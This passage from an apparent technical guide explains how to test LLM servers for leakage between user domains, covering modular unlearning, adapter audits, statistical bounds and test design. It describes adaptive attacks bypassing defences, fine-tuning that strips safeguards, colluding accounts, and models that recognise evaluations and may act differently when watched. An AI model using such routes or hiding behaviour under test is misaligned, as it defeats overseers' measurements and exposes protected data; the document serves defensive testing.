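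A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The data consisted of 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four sensitive subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cyber-security and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to the filtered models, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject. An attacker with much more data could probably recover part of the skill, as with a filtered model.

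In these tests, GRAM's modules worked just as well with all four on, while adapters got worse when combined, as Jayaraman and colleagues also found. GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels. When half of the training data had no labels, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Those two methods treat an unlabelled cyber paper as general text, so the shared weights always learn from it.

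Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more data for the larger ones. GRAM's results stayed close to the filtered model's at every size. In both, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with every subject, while large ones learn more that is specific to each subject and that they can't learn from other texts. The trend is encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one training run each.

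If an ordinary training run takes computing power $C$, training a separate filtered model for each of $N$ profiles takes $N \times C$, while GRAM takes about $C$. The experiments had five profiles, the core alone and the core with each of the four modules, so GRAM needed about a fifth of the computing power. It also saves memory. Four modules add about 197 million parameters to an 800-million-parameter model, bringing the total to roughly a billion, whereas five separate models have about four billion.

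The separation might still fail in a real assistant. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could write an exploit. They don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would preserve the separation. Some skills may also overlap too much to separate. The core in the realistic experiment learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, and a model that understands code very well might find flaws in railway software without having read a paper on security.

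### What an attacker must not have

| Method | The skill during a clerk's request | What the attacker must lack | Largest test described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and access tiers | Present in the weights, with the answer withheld | A jailbreak, an approved account and the weights | Commercial frontier models |
| Gated ranks | Slightly reduced in tests | Control of the setting, an accomplice with a different profile, the weights and possibly a prompt that defeats the gate | 1.7 billion parameters |
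| GRAM with the module off | Mostly absent, with some traces in the core | The right to switch the module on, the module's weights, or enough data and computing power to retrain the skill | 5 billion parameters |
| A separate filtered model | Never trained on directly | Access to the full model, or enough data and computing power to teach the skill | 5 billion parameters |

Classifiers are the only method in the table that is ready for a model the headquarters could buy today, and the only one that leaves the skill fully intact. If a developer trained a frontier model with GRAM, the headquarters could also keep a classifier in front of it for skills that had no module or had leaked into the core.

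Gates and modules change the KV cache, so the cache keys have to include the gate or module setting, as they do with adapters. A clerk could also paste a manual on software flaws into the context, and the core might learn enough from it to help with such flaws.

A thief with a planner's password gets past the tiers, the gates and the modules. If a thief steals a server that relies on a classifier or a gate, the stolen weights contain the whole skill and can be run without the restriction. With GRAM, headquarters can delete the cyber module before installing the model on the office network, so a machine stolen from the clerks would not contain the part in which most of the skill was trained.

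## How is leakage between domains tested?

A vendor who offers the headquarters a shared server will probably also offer test results. These matter even where a proof exists, because bugs in the software may break the proof's assumptions. No proof exists for prompt rules, trained behaviour or withheld skills, so the headquarters has to rely on tests for these.

### What counts as a leak

Before testing, the headquarters has to define a leak for each route:

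| Type of leak | What the tester does | What counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A secret repeated | Plants a unique string in the planners' data | The string, or a recognisable version of it, reaches a clerk |
| A secret inferred | Changes the month in the timetable | Someone who sees only the clerks' output can guess the month better than chance |
| A timing difference | Changes the planners' text or workload | The clerks' response times change by more than chance would explain |
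| A restricted task completed | Tries to get attack code with a clerk's login | The code works, or helps more than the policy allows |
| Behaviour from the wrong domain | Sends clerks' requests that resemble planners' requests | The answers follow the planners' policy more often than those of a model trained only for the office |

The tester has to check everything a clerk can observe, including tool calls, file names, error messages and refusals. The tester should also set the thresholds for what counts as a leak in advance. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to decide afterwards that "early spring" in a letter to a supplier was too vague to reveal March.

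### Changing only the timetable

To test whether the timetable affects the clerks' answers, the tester can do the two-run comparison on the real service, changing only the month in the timetable from March to May. If both runs use the same seeds and the server always adds numbers in the same order, a single changed word shows that information from the planners' domain reached the clerk. On an ordinary server, the order can vary, and the resulting rounding differences can also change a word. The tester should therefore also compare two runs that both use March, to see how much the answers vary when the secret stays the same.

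With fresh random seeds, the tester compares distributions of answers. Suppose a model trained on the planners' files guesses March for the next big railway move in 20% of answers when the timetable gives March, and in 7.3% when it gives May. The tester then needs about 110 answers from each run for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many answers.

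Longer texts can differ in many ways at once. Zhou and colleagues describe a method called model equality testing, which researchers developed to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises. It scores the similarity $k$ of pairs of answers as strings of characters. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the March run and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the May run, the difference between the runs is

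$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$,

where $E$ is the average over many pairs. The result is zero on average if both runs produce the same distribution of answers, and positive if answers resemble others from their own run more than those from the other run. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the tester can shuffle the labels "March" and "May" many times and recalculate.

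Testers can compare response times in the same way. Gu and colleagues did this in an audit of commercial caches and found that 7 of 17 providers shared caches between users in late 2024, according to Zhou and colleagues.

A paired test covers only the secrets that the tester changes between runs. If the port is the same in both runs, the test can't show whether it leaks.

### Planting a secret string

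The tester can also put a random string such as "K7QX2M9T" in the planners' documents and search for it in everything the clerks receive. There are $36^8$, or about 2.8 trillion, strings of eight letters and digits, so a single appearance is practically proof of a leak. If the document index, the memory, the logs and the adapter's training data each contain a different string, the tester can tell which one leaked.

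Not finding the string is much weaker evidence than finding it. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a system in which a mask is supposed to hide one role's private block of text from another role. The experimenters inserted random strings and absurd claims into the private block. The other role repeated none of them, even when the mask was off and it could read the whole block. A headquarters that relied on this test would have approved the system even with the mask off.

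A paired test did show the difference. The experimenters took a text that the other role might write and calculated its probability with the original private block and with a changed one. Their measure of influence was 54.4% without the mask and 13.6% with it. Changing the block shifted the log-probability by an average of 0.068 per token without the mask and 0.022 with it, or about 7% and 2% of each token's probability. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which an operator has but a customer of a commercial service may not have.

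Asking for the secret directly is just as weak a test. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models that each had to keep a number secret. It used four different numbers and five prompts, ranging from "What is your secret code?" to an order to repeat the entire system prompt. None of the 160 requests revealed the number. But programs that analysed the models' other output detected information about it, much as readers could identify the secret words behind Holtzman and West's stories.

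### Measuring a leak in bits

The tester can express such indirect leaks in bits. A secret month that could equally well be any of the twelve contains $\log_2 12 \approx 3.585$ bits. Suppose the model names the true month in 20% of its guesses and each of the others in 7.3%, whichever month is true. The information in one answer is then the uncertainty about what the model will say when the month is unknown, minus the uncertainty that remains when it is known:

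$I = \log_2 12 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{11} \approx 3.585 - 0.464 - 3.025 \approx 0.095$ bits.

At that rate, a clerk needs at least $3.585 / 0.095 \approx 38$ answers to learn the month with certainty, and in practice more.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a more general lower limit on the number of requests an attacker needs, $\log(1/\varepsilon)/I$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error probability the attacker accepts and $I$ is the information leaked per request. Halving the leak doubles this number. Reducing the accepted error from 10% to 1% also only doubles it, so an attacker who can be fairly sure of a secret can usually become very sure with a moderate number of extra requests. The leak also depends on what users can see. The paper's experiments compared services that show only the answer with services that also show the model's reasoning, its scores for possible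 tokens, or both.

An estimate of $I$ can be too high or too low. With 1,000 answers spread over twelve versions of the timetable, the simplest estimate would be about 0.09 bits even if nothing leaked, because it counts random variation as information. Shuffling the labels reveals this error. *Bits Leaked per Query* instead uses estimates that approach the true value from below. If such an estimate is too low, the calculated number of requests is too high, and the service looks safer than it is.

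The average leak in bits can also be small even when a rare answer reveals the whole secret. If one answer in 10,000 states the month outright and the rest reveal nothing, the average is less than 0.0004 bits per answer.

### An audit of separate adapters

Jayaraman and colleagues, who gave each domain its own adapter, also designed an audit to check that a server uses the right one. They describe it as a game between an auditor and the system. To check whether planning data is available to clerks, the game would go as follows:

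1. The auditor logs in with access to the planning domain and asks a question about the planners' documents.
2. The system checks the login and returns the model's answer.
3. The auditor logs in with access to the clerks' domain and asks the same question.
4. The system checks this login and returns an answer.
5. The auditor scores how relevant each answer is to the planning domain, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$, the auditor concludes that the access control works.

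The two logins must have no domain in common, since shared access would shrink the difference. Real planners may also read the clerks' documents, so the auditor needs a special account that can read only the planning domain.

Jayaraman and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. The Utility Gap Index compares the quality of the answers. If $U_i(q_i)$ is the quality of answers to questions about domain $i$ with that domain's adapter, and $U_j(q_i)$ is the quality with another domain's adapter, the index is the average of

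$|U_i(q_i) - U_j(q_i)|$

over all pairs of domains. If the planners' adapter answers 70% of questions about their documents correctly and the clerks' adapter answers 20%, the gap is 0.5.

The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures the model's prediction error, which is usually lower on training texts. The "reference" version subtracts the base model's error, so that a text doesn't look familiar just because it is easy to predict. The auditor activates one domain's adapter and tests whether the attack can separate that domain's training texts from another domain's. The result is often reported as the AUC, the probability that a random text from the active domain scores as more familiar than a random text from the other domain. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation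 gives 1. A high value indicates that the server has loaded the correct adapter, although privacy researchers usually want a low one when they use the same attack.

The table shows the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B when each user had access to one domain. In the last column, a single adapter served all the domains, and a prompt such as "use domain 1" was supposed to keep them apart.

| Data | Domains | Separate adapters, simple attack | Separate adapters, reference attack | Prompt only, reference attack |
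|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, hazardous subjects | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| RCV1, news articles | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| PubMedQA, medical articles | 10 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The prompt barely separated the domains. Jayaraman and colleagues think it had little effect on the model because the prompts for different domains differed by only one or two tokens.

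The utility gap was harder to interpret. It was about 0.50 on SimpleQA but close to zero on PubMedQA, although the adapters were just as separate. An algorithm had divided the medical articles into ten artificial domains, so what the model learned from one helped with the others. For exact answers, Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 enough evidence that access control works. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that it has failed. When they merged the adapters of two GPQA domains, the gap in exact answers fell to 0.05 on Llama because merging made the permitted answers worse.

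A high score on either index doesn't prove that the clerks' adapter contains no secrets. Suppose someone accidentally trained it on a fraction $f$ of the planners' documents. Those documents would look just like the clerks' own, so an otherwise perfect AUC would fall only to

$(1 - f) \times 1 + f \times 0.5 = 1 - f/2$.

If $f$ is one in a thousand, the AUC is 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00 even if one of the documents is the timetable. A utility gap of 0.5 has a similar problem, because it doesn't show whether the clerks' 20% came from general knowledge or from misfiled documents. To find out, the auditor would have to compare the clerks' adapter with one known to have been trained without the planners' files.

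The index is also only as reliable as the attack it is based on. On PubMedQA, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the simple attack recognised 16% of the training texts and the reference attack recognised 98%. The audit assumes that nobody tampers with login credentials, so it doesn't cover a thief with a planner's password.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a tester sends $n$ requests and finds no leak. If each request has an independent probability $p$ of leaking, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

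$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p \approx 3/n$.

This is the 95% upper bound, known as the rule of three. The last column applies it to a service with 10 million requests a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks per day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

To show that the service leaks at most once a day, the tester would need as many leak-free trials as the service handles requests in three days. The 160 direct requests for a secret number amount to only 20 per model. Even if those 20 requests were independent, each model could still reveal its number in up to 14% of such requests.

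Repeating the same questions gives less evidence than asking new ones. If a tester asks 300 questions 100 times each, the share of questions that can cause a leak could still be as high as 1%, even if none of the 30,000 answers leaks. Imperfect scoring also weakens the bound. If the program or model that checks the answers catches only 80% of leaks, the bound after 30,000 clean trials rises to $3/(0.8 \times 30{,}000)$, or 1,250 leaks a day.

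### When the attacker chooses the questions

The rule of three also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Suppose one wording in 100,000 always makes the model reveal the timetable. A tester who runs 30,000 random trials has a 74% chance of never trying such a wording. Ordinary clerks, who word their requests at random, would cause a leak about once in 100,000 requests. But a malicious clerk who finds a wording that works can reuse it and get the timetable every time.

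Attackers learn from each refusal and change their next message accordingly. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Nasr and colleagues that used automatic search methods and human testers to attack twelve defences. The attacks bypassed all twelve, most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Another study tested eight defences against injected instructions, and attacks adapted to each defence bypassed all eight, with success rates above 50%.

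Few developers test for this. Of the 20 defences in Zhou and colleagues' survey that were meant to keep models within their rules, 5 had a full test with adaptive attacks, 7 had a partial one and 8 had none. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the attackers full knowledge of the defence and reporting how many requests and how much computing power they used. The headquarters would learn much more from a result such as "no leak in 5,000 attempts by ten skilled people who had read the prompt rule" than from a success rate on a fixed list of attacks, but neither would put an upper bound on what a better attacker could achieve. The two-run proof doesn't have this weakness, because it already covers a clerk who chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

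### A detector that failed on new questions

Testers can also mislead themselves by searching for a result and measuring it on the same data. Vanagas and colleagues, who restricted a model's skills by switching off part of its computation, guarded against this by searching on one half of their questions and measuring the final results on the other.

Their probe of the model's internal state could show whether a restriction had removed knowledge or only masked it, but an outside tester sees only the model's answers. So they proposed a test that would need only those answers. The tester would add a second restriction and check whether the first still suppressed the knowledge. If the model starts giving right answers again, the first restriction was probably only masking what it knew.

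If this was correct, the restrictions that the probe identified as masking should also be the ones whose effect faded when combined with others. On the questions used for the search, the correlation across 13 restrictions was 0.88. Random reshuffling would produce a correlation that strong only about once in 10,000 times. On the new questions, it was −0.39, which is in the wrong direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

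The first result was misleading because Vanagas and colleagues had trained the probe on the same half of the data they used to score and choose the restrictions, so chance features of those questions affected both measurements. For chemistry, masking appeared to be 53% of what a pure filter would produce on the search half, but only 7% on the new half. The low probability of a chance match didn't rule out this error, because the calculation didn't account for the search.

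The headquarters could make the same mistake when writing a prompt rule. Suppose an administrator tries 100 versions on the same 100 questions, and every version has a true leak rate of 5%. The chance that at least one version will leak no more than once is 98%. The administrator would choose that version and report a leak rate of 1% or less. Testing it on a fresh set of questions would correct the error, but only if nobody uses those questions to revise the rule.

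### Hidden skills and shared accounts

The tester also needs to know how easily a withheld skill would come back. The strongest common method is to fine-tune a copy of the clerks' version on examples of the forbidden task. A sudden recovery suggests that the skill was only hidden, as when Greenblatt and colleagues recovered a password-locked ability with a single good example.

Some of the improvement may be new learning, so the tester should also fine-tune a comparison model that never had the skill on the same examples. Suppose the clerks' version writes working attack code for 5% of test programs before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, while the comparison model rises from 5% to 12%. The 28-point difference between their gains is probably hidden skill. Roland and colleagues' filtered models were the comparison models in the tests of GRAM. Large commercial models usually have no such comparison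 model.

Customers can carry out this attack themselves if a service offers fine-tuning. In an older case described by Zhou and colleagues, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safeguards. A service that allows fine-tuning therefore has to rerun its safety tests on each customer's version.

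Testers should also simulate users who work together, which means pooling the answers from several accounts before trying to guess the secret. At 0.095 bits per answer, one clerk needs at least 38 answers to learn the month. Ten clerks could collect them by asking four questions each, so a limit of ten questions per account wouldn't stop them.

For capabilities, the tester should use the join of the profiles of everyone who lacks permission. This setting also covers every smaller group if tighter restrictions never improve the model's performance. They sometimes did in Vanagas and colleagues' experiments, so the tester should also try a few smaller groups.

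### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. A new adapter, a different system prompt or an update to the serving engine can open a route for leakage that was closed before. The headquarters therefore needs tests it can rerun automatically, including the paired tests and the search for planted strings.

Providers may also change a model without telling their customers. An audit in mid-2024 used model equality testing to compare 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the original weights, and 11 of them gave different distributions of answers. In its designers' trials, with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a change 77.4% of the time, so it can miss one. Zhou and colleagues note that customers of a closed model don't have the original weights, but can compare its current answers with ones they collected earlier. A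 difference would be a reason to repeat the leakage tests, though it wouldn't show whether the new version leaks more.

The headquarters should test the complete service as well as its parts. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which components around a model, such as output filters, leaked information about the training data even though the model alone had a privacy guarantee. None of the 120 studies in their survey tested how protections at different layers of a service work together.

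### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. If a model guards the timetable more carefully when it recognises a test, the measured leak rate will be too low. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never leaks in those. If it leaks at rate $p$ in ordinary use, the tester will measure

$(1 - r) \times p$.

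With $r$ at 9%, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.11%. With $r$ at 95%, it means 2%.

According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such statements give only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use with accuracy well above chance.

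Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic altered the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested, and that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. The study examined stated recognition in models with public weights, so it doesn't rule out an effect from unstated recognition or in other models. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

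Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. The paper proposes an audit called TRACE that limits a safety claim to the conditions in which the evidence supports it.

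Testers can measure how recognisable a test is with *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a public tool that mixes records of tests and ordinary use and scores how well models tell them apart. The headquarters could use it to compare drafts of its own leakage tests. A secret code next to an order never to reveal it probably looks like a test, while a timetable among ordinary emails about fuel and hotel rooms looks more like daily work.

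Some tests don't have this problem. Recognising a test doesn't help a model hide a shared cache, because the time saved by a cache hit depends on the server. To test prompt rules and trained behaviour, the headquarters could plant a false timetable in the live system and, over several weeks, check whether it appears in answers to the clerks' ordinary questions. A leak would reveal only a false date. The planners would have to know which timetable is false. The test could also take a long time to produce enough relevant answers, because the clerks' everyday questions might rarely touch on the move.
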